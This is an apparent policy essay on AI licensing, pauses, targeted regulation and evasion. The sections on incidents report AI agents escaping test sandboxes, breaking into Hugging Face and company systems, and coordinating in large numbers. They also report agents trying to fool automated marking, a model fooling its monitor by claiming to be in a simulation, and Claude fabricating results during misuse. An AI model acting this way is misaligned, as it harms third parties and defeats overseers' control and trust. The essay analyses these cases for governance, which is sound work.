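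Some people want the United States to act without waiting for anyone else. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, called in November for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and let companies keep selling their existing models. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. He thought the midterm elections had given politicians in Washington room to discuss such an intervention.

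Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered on the same panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated for a ban on only the largest runs, since inspectors would be watching a small number of enormous buildings. His claim becomes more plausible as training gets cheaper.

The AI Futures Project would also start with domestic measures. Its simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training. A later stage might require 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, so that rivals would share the benefit of any capability research disguised as safety work. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again. The group thinks domestic measures can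 gain "at most a year or so" of time, and would turn them into an international agreement as soon as possible. Its members disagree about whether to slow down sharply today, but agree on doing so once AI can replace a company's human software engineers.

A second camp wants the leading developers to slow down together. At the end of July 2026, employees of the AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the letter with 1,224 signatures, and The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the employers. Fortune (2026) reports that a central worry of the signatories is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of designing and training their successors.

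The letter says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. This is less than the letter's reputation suggests; as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, it does not call for a stop or a pause. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) goes further, urging the laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties can verify, and to set it up immediately rather than wait for legislation. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had already proposed that developers test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities and coordinate pauses when a model fails.

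Amodei takes this view. His September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step may break antitrust law because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei wants the government to permit it. For the third, The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

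Amodei treats a pause as a distant possibility in an agreement with China and rejects it as a policy for now. In a second essay, on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he instead wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. The rules would cover only frontier companies, but they would be compulsory, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. Anthropic has meanwhile delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

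Amodei's "year or two" is ambitious for a slowdown that China doesn't join. If the United States leads by six months, even a complete halt would keep China behind the frontier for two years only if f were 0.25 or lower, which is below the range implied by the AI Futures figures. Amodei would try to lower f with chip controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation. The more the leaders slow down, the more they need those measures to work.

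A third camp thinks that only a treaty would be enough. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. They accept the core of the evasion argument, that if only cautious actors stop, the others will carry on. They think that without enforcement elsewhere, even a deal between the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Under their draft agreement, the two powers would therefore lead a coalition, using benefits and sanctions to bring in other countries and disrupting dangerous projects outside it if necessary. They want to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, potentially for decades.

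The agreement would combine a moratorium with a licence by prohibiting training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requiring approval for anything between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and the imagined company's run would use fifty times that limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The limit is 16 because that many H100s, running at 40% of full speed, would take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, to counter the falling cost of training.

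Hodak's objection is stronger against this agreement than against Hendrycks, because the agreement would cover university departments and small firms and police what researchers study. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI and America's technological lead, create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and expose sensitive information to inspectors. They also say the political will for it does not exist yet. Two separate questions are whether inspectors could find hidden training and whether governments would ever lift such a ban.

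### Beijing's answer and the companies' motives

China's public response to Amodei's first essay was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun alleged fearmongering and warned that "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and Beijing said the appeals came from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, calling the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

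Beijing had some reason to read it that way. Amodei asked China to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to cut off China's chip supply and keep the country behind. A government can reject those terms and still be open to limits that bind both sides equally, so Beijing's response is poor evidence about a treaty like MIRI's. It is better evidence against a slowdown by the democracies that relies on China following their example.

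Many people at home doubt the companies' motives too. Alberto says one common reading of Amodei's first essay is that it was "a marketing ploy" before Anthropic's share sale, though he takes the warning at face value himself. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A costly licence that three companies can afford and a fourth cannot would fit Stigler's theory. Anderljung and colleagues recognised this problem in 2023 and suggested subsidies for smaller developers.

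Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's second essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. A company hoping to use a strict licence to shut out competitors would be unlikely to support such a bill. Anthropic looks more like a company that wants credit for strict rules without having to follow them. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project also worry that under Amodei's plan developers would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because nobody yet knows how to judge reliably what a new model might do.

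These suspicions are a good reason not to let the companies write the rules. But they have little bearing on how fast an evader could move, and they don't apply to MIRI, which has no frontier model to sell. Bullock proposes testing Anthropic's sincerity by writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking the company to say publicly whether it supports it.

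## The argument for targeted governance

Anthropic argued for targeted rules well before Amodei's November essay. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject licensing as unenforceable, also want targeted measures, but very different ones. Targeted governance covers binding duties on the largest developers, controls at the points where someone could use AI to cause harm, and investment in resilience. The evasion argument applies much more strongly to developer duties than to the other two, but Congress and the states are mostly working on developer duties.

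### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024) offered the company's own safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a prototype for the law. That plan requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. Anthropic wanted every frontier developer to publish a similar plan and its test results, and wanted some way to verify those publications. Because a company could meet those requirements with a very weak plan, Anthropic argued that the law should also reward better practice, for instance by specifying the dangers each plan must address, though it admitted that it did not know which incentives would work best. It also wanted the rules to be simple, because burdensome or illogical ones could discredit the whole effort to prevent catastrophes.

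Anthropic (2026) supplied many of the details in June with its *Advanced AI Framework*. Its duties would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies covered as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

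These companies would test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would get access to the most capable models and the uncensored risk report, then publish its own opinion.

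The imagined company's run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is large enough to meet the compute test, but the company might not meet the financial one. At the chip price implied by MIRI's draft treaty, about $31,000 each, its 20,000 chips would cost about $625 million. If it had few customers and spent less than $1 billion a year, it would have no obligations to the government. That is good for a harmless small company, but less so if the model is dangerous.

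In June Anthropic offered several options for blocking a dangerous model. An agency might act when a developer had skipped its reports, hired an unsuitable evaluator or given the evaluator too little access. It might also act when an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go through a court.

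The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October is narrower. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The procedure would go like this:

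1. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department, whom the developer may pay, finds such a risk.
2. The evaluator reports it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department asks a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides.

The draft does not include automated AI research, one of the four dangers Anthropic named in June, among the grounds for blocking a model. It would also override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports, although Anthropic said in June that Congress should do this only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no disclosed incident has yet caused enough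 damage or deaths to meet the draft's threshold, so a judge would have to act on a prediction.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that, under the draft bill, no other federal agency or official could halt a model on its own authority. Anthropic has its own reasons to want this. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model on 12 June, ten days after an executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that month. The think tank argues that the administration's steps amount to a licensing regime. They at least show that officials can quickly stop a known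 American company without a licensing law.

### What is law and what is pending

In the United States, only states have passed binding laws of this type. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted SB 315. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* described SB 53, then still a bill, as requiring large developers to publish safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, with fines for violations. Anthropic supported all three laws, along with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

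That code is a voluntary way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act has placed on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The imagined company would have to comply if it offered its model in Europe.

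The most detailed federal bill is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning, so the imagined company's run would fall below the threshold. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill counts affiliated companies together, so a developer could not stay under those amounts by splitting up.

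A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need assessments by a licensed "independent verification organization". The licence applies to these inspectors, who would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. An inspector could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be badly protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, so they can change with the technology.

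The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. Defying an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million and possible criminal liability, according to PolicyRisk, another bill-tracking site. The maximum fine would be one-thousandth of the three-year spending required to qualify as a very large developer.

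The bill would also let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, even though they would have to take better algorithms into account when setting it. This is a serious flaw because, as algorithms improve, developers could train models as capable as those the bill would cover today while staying under the threshold, with no need to hide anything.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, however, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits of recursive self-improvement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate bill that senators were negotiating, before any text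 was public. That bill would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September the president and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. No court can enforce the accord, which AP described as an agreement to "self-police".

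### Controls where the harm is done

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may need a piece of DNA, and commercial suppliers will make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends them. A supplier that screens orders compares the sequence with known hazards and checks who the customer is. These checks apply whether the customer used a licensed model, a stolen one or a library book.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, suggest that controlling such materials may do more against biological weapons than registering language models. They looked at a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots advised students without scientific training on how someone might cause a pandemic, and found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers. That comparison is out of date. By October 2024, Anthropic was already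 describing the extra help from a frontier model as growing rapidly, though still fairly small. But the case for controlling materials gets stronger as models improve, because more people will have the knowledge and lack only the materials.

Suppliers can evade rules too. In the same exercise, the chatbots named DNA companies that were unlikely to screen orders. Anthropic would therefore make screening compulsory for all suppliers and for manufacturers of benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. Buyers could still avoid screening by ordering from a supplier in a country without such a law.

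Governments can also regulate particular uses of AI. A state might set rules for software that recommends whether a court should grant bail, regardless of who built the underlying model. The court is easy to find and has little reason to hide which software it uses.

Anthropic rejects regulation by use as a general approach because a chatbot that summarises documents might also help with a cyberattack. It wants the law to deal with the model instead of trying to anticipate every use, though it concedes that distinctions by use may suit some business products. Guha and colleagues accept that these models are general but draw nearly the opposite conclusion about standards. They argue that crash tests work because they imitate real accidents, whereas nobody knows all the uses of a general model when it is new. The two positions fit different harms. An evaluator can test whether a model helps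 with pathogens without knowing who will use it, but has to know how a court will use it to tell whether it will treat defendants fairly.

Anthropic also argues for regulating the model on the grounds that training one takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, which makes training the easiest stage to track. Defenders of licensing rely on the same premise. If it is true, a government can find the developers who need a licence as easily as those who must report to it. Developers would be harder to find under either rule if training became cheap enough to make the premise false.

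### Preparing for capabilities to spread

A cyberattack needs no special materials, so there is no equivalent of the DNA supplier. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience instead. They give the example of phishing, in which a criminal writes an email to trick someone into revealing a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't reliably tell a criminal from a marketing department. The better defences act after the email is sent, in email filters and web browsers, and they work whether the email was written by a person or by any AI model.

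Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If only a few companies hold a powerful technology, each becomes a single point of failure, and everyone else has less opportunity to build defences before the technology leaks. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt.

Anthropic proposes resilience measures as well as duties on developers. It wants governments to stockpile reusable respirators, monitor for unknown pathogens, and keep spare control equipment for electricity and water networks. These measures would help whether or not an attack involved AI, and the respirators would be just as useful in a natural pandemic. Many of the measures would take years, so governments can't wait for a crisis to start them.

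A policy based on resilience alone is vulnerable because defenders need time to fix flaws. Anthropic says that in 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and other software. It wants the public bodies that coordinate repairs to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports as they do now, in under a week each. Defenders benefit from such a model only if they fix the flaws before attackers have a similar one. The estimates of falling training costs given earlier imply that the cost of a capability falls 100-fold in about one to four years. A rule that keeps attackers from stealing or copying the original model can preserve some of that time for repairs, so nonproliferation can support resilience even if it eventually fails.

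### Which rules officials could run

Guha and colleagues compared disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found practical problems with all of them. Disclosure rules may require information that nobody can collect, and officials need expertise to check what they receive. Registration could overwhelm a regulator even if it covered only a small fraction of available models, since the website Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000 at the time. A developer might also escape registration by adjusting a model to fail a test for a dangerous ability that it still had.

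Licensing has the same difficulties and some of its own. Officials must decide in advance what would justify refusing a license, and researchers had no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk. Companies also update their models often, and an update can change how dangerous a model is, so the agency must decide which updates need new approval. Auditing avoids some of these problems but is expensive. No federal agency had the resources to audit AI itself, and private auditors may be too close to the companies that pay them.

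The article recommends starting with incident reporting and government oversight of private auditors, and advises against a new AI superagency. It favors incident reporting because officials know too little about emerging risks to choose good rules. Even incident reporting needs some kind of register, or officials can't tell whether two reports concern the same model. The FRONTIER Act's licensed inspectors are one answer to the worry about auditors. Anthropic's draft, which lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result, is a weaker one.

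### Evasion undermines targeted duties too

A hidden laboratory that ignores a licensing law will not publish a safety report either. The table shows how each instrument affects developers that obey the rules and those that do not, and includes a licence for comparison.

| Instrument | A developer that complies | A developer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Publishes safety information and reports incidents | Risks penalties if the state can identify and reach it |
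| EU duties | Tests its largest models, reduces risks and reports incidents | Risks penalties on its European business; escapes if it stays out of Europe |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Publishes a safety plan and pays for audits; the largest face licensed inspectors | Risks penalties or an emergency order once officials know about the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Tests its models and opens them to an evaluator | A judge could suspend the model, but no evaluator is there to raise the alarm |
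| White House accord | Adopts internal controls and an outside auditor | No penalty |
| Gene-synthesis screening | No duty | Its users still can't get dangerous DNA from a supplier that screens |
| Rules on uses | Little or no duty unless it also runs the regulated service | Customers within the law's reach must still obey |
| Resilience | No duty | An attack using its model does less damage |
| Licence | Waits for permission | Breaks the law by training at all; risks penalties if found and reached |

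The evasion argument supports only measures that work without the developer's cooperation, such as resilience and controls at the point of harm. Anyone who calls licences useless because bad actors will ignore them therefore can't offer SB 53 as the remedy, since disclosure also depends on the developer's cooperation. Licensing even has a small advantage over disclosure, because an unlicensed training run is itself an offence. Under a disclosure law, an inspector who found the run would still have to establish that the developer was large enough to be covered and had failed to publish the required information.

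Supporters of developer duties can reply that lighter rules leave less reason to evade. A company does better by evading when

c > pF + h

where c is the cost of obeying, p the chance of being caught, F the penalty, and h the cost of hiding, such as lost customers and staff. Take a one-in-ten chance of being caught and a fine of $10 million, the FRONTIER Act's maximum civil penalty for defying an emergency order. The expected fine is $1 million, so a company that can write its safety report for less has no financial reason to evade. A six-month wait for a licence costs far more. If the imagined company's $625 million of chips last five years, leaving them idle for that long wastes about $62 million. It would then pay to evade unless hiding cost at least $61 million.

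The reply is sound for ordinary companies, though supporters of licensing can also change the result by increasing F, as the 20-year prison sentences in the Sanders and Casar bill would do. The reply fails for a criminal group or a foreign military laboratory, because publishing would reveal the project.

Light duties also need enforcement. Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which almost 55% of the sample broke federal rules on reporting results, despite possible fines of thousands of dollars a day. Officials had avoided punishing anyone, so the chance of a penalty was close to zero. But companies do respond to modest duties when they think someone may check. Guha and colleagues also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register.

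Duties on developers who comply can also hinder those who don't. Many evaders depend on theft or distillation, and Anthropic's framework would require the largest developers to guard against theft and would set up channels for them to report distillation. This is probably the best reason to keep such duties despite evasion, but it applies equally to a licence that makes security a condition of training.

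Relying only on resilience and controls at the point of harm would also leave governments poorly prepared for loss of control over AI. Anthropic acknowledges that plans for resilience against this threat are much less developed than those for biological and cyber threats. Screening DNA orders, for example, would do little about a model that copies itself out of a data centre. To address that danger, governments still depend heavily on what happens inside the company that builds the model.

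### A promise to pause

If companies willingly obey light rules, they might also keep promises without any law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of this. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A year later, in its essay on targeted regulation, it said companies could follow such policies and remain competitive.

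On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to stop with promises that are mostly about planning and disclosure. The revised text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

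Anthropic wrote the rule and was free to change it, so changing it was not evasion. Any signatory of the White House accord is likewise free to withdraw. Anthropic's explanation is an argument for rules that also bind competitors, but it doesn't settle whether those rules should be disclosure duties or licences. One company's decision is limited evidence, and Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks in training its next model shows that a developer will sometimes hold back alone. But a delay of weeks is a much smaller commitment than the old promise, which could have stopped the company for as long as adequate safeguards did not exist.

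## Whether the danger comes from known developers or from evaders

Critics and defenders of licensing largely agree that training costs are falling and that few companies train frontier models today. Their first real disagreement is about who will cause the worst harm.

A licence applies to the right party if the greatest risk is that a frontier company loses control of its own system, and a small group that evades the rule with a weaker model then matters much less. But if the greatest risk is misuse by people who already break the law, they will never apply for a licence, and licensing developers only delays their access. In 2023 both sides argued mostly from hypothetical cases, but there are now real ones.

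### Agents that got out of their tests

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a long task by itself, running software and choosing its next step. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems. It confined each agent to a virtual computer that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got round the controls and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share open-weight models. They took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of this.

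Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. But they took no payment, and they say they noted any important removal.

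The agents were trying to cheat. Many had impossible tasks, and they looked for details of the automatic marking so that they could fool it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The effort didn't help them, because OpenAI's marking did not include the check they were trying to defeat. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to help, but over 90% of those active at its height joined in.

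In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this was one of several warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that, in 141,006 test runs, its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, had left them connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database and carried on after recognising that the company was real.

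Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and it at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. It later withdrew that judgement. In a fuller assessment that included a fourth incident, from January, Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task.

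ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May and stopped each time before doing further damage. A Meta model hacked one company, and Fortune (2026) traces that case to Irregular as well, so the four companies' incidents are not four independent pieces of evidence. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that people had mistakenly left the connection open for the Meta and Anthropic models, whereas OpenAI's agents forced their own way out. But a bad contractor doesn't explain every incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions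 there too.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a talk in which Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 open letter, calls such cases "significant loss of control events". It also cites a United Nations panel, which defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents fit this definition only partly. Nobody constrained them for days because nobody had noticed, but OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day its alarm went off. The damage was also tiny compared with the catastrophes that licences are meant to prevent. The incidents are good evidence that frontier companies can lose track of their own systems, but much weaker evidence that they could not regain control.

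### What a licence would have changed

A government could have enforced a licence against any of these four companies, but the licence would have had to cover testing as well as release. The incidents happened during testing, often before release, and the main model involved at OpenAI was never going to be released. A rule like Jayapal's, which requires approval before a high-risk model goes on sale, would have come too late. Released products were also safer. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with the public ChatGPT product's settings, and Anthropic says the safeguards on a released model would have blocked its three main incidents.

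A licence to train, of the kind Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, would have covered these models, but an official reading the companies' paperwork in June would probably have granted one. OpenAI had tested its confinement system and thought it sound, and Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

Continuous supervision looks more useful than a single decision. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. But such monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tried a similar monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the attack because the model's claims to be in a simulation also misled the monitor.

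The agents escaped from tests of dangerous abilities, which nearly every proposal for licensing or targeted rules would make compulsory. More tests would mean more chances to escape unless the law also set containment standards. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. None of these needs a general licence, although a licence could include them all.

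The companies' record on disclosure is mixed. Google notified the authorities of the May incident, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, but saw no need to tell the public, who learned of it from a newspaper in September. In a letter, the Office of Representative Casar complains that an April incident at Anthropic went undetected for about three months, and that the company began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident wasn't found until August. A duty to report incidents within 15 days, as in California's law, does little about incidents the company hasn't noticed, so it needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

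Outside reviewers can also disagree with a company about its own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, argues that governments should build this kind of expertise themselves, because companies that profit from the products should not decide alone how much risk everyone else bears. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after the incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), but each company chose when to stop and restart.

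### Misuse by people outside the law

Anthropic reported the best-known case of misuse in November 2025. It said a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude that September to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Claude also fabricated some results, so the operators had to check its output. This account comes only from Anthropic, which makes Claude and published few of the technical details outsiders would need to confirm it.

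GTG-1002 used Anthropic's commercial service and got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security firm. Anthropic caught the group because it was already monitoring its customers, so a licence requiring it to do so would have added little. Someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware has no provider to notice them.

Ordinary criminals can use less capable models. AI Incident Database's *Google Cloud* page summarises a lawsuit in which Google alleges that a China-based network used Gemini and other AI tools to build phishing sites and sent 2.5 million text messages in two weeks of May 2026. Even if the allegations are true, the network might have sent as many messages without AI. But a model well behind the frontier can write a fake delivery notice, so licensing frontier models would not stop criminals from using AI for phishing.

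### How soon open models catch up

The delay a licence can achieve for new frontier capabilities depends on how soon an open-weight model has them too. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. This lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score on a capability index like the one Ho and colleagues built. The UK AI Security Institute compared them on cyber tasks alone and in July 2026 put the gap at four to seven months.

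Suppose a closed model released in January is the first that can find serious software flaws cheaply. On these figures, criminals could download a similar model four to seven months later, between May and August. That lag is the evader's starting distance L in the earlier model of a leaky pause. Criminals would not have to pay for training, so it doesn't matter how many years it would take before they could afford to train such a model themselves. A licence on publishing model parameters could block American releases, but some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which would not need a US licence.

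Both estimates may understate the gap. An open model can match a closed one on tests and still be less useful in a messy real attack, particularly if its developer tuned it for such tests. Companies also keep their newest models to themselves for a while. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released by November. Open models are further behind these three than behind any model on sale.

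The lag affects accidents as well as misuse. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities" to those behind the Hugging Face attack. A lag of four to seven months from July 2026 would mean they do so between November 2026 and February 2027, or later if the unreleased model was well ahead of the market. After that, a company of ten people could have the same accident, and no licensed developer could switch the agents off.

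An incident in October came close to this. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that agents run by a small research firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to break into Epoch AI's website while looking for answers to problems that did not exist. About 40 agents took part at the start, and some posed as Epoch AI employees. The firm says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards switched on, though Epoch AI has not verified which model it was. The researchers had told the agents never to give up, so this was hardly normal use. But a licence to train would have covered only Google, which trained the model, and not the customer that set the task and chose the instructions.

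### What a beginner gains in the laboratory

A small group could do the most damage by misusing AI for biological weapons, and there is one good experiment on how much AI helps beginners with the practical work. In a study published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks stood in for steps in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

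The result is imprecise because there were so few successes. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% range for the true difference from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. So the trial rules out a large jump in completion but not a near doubling. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling these, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

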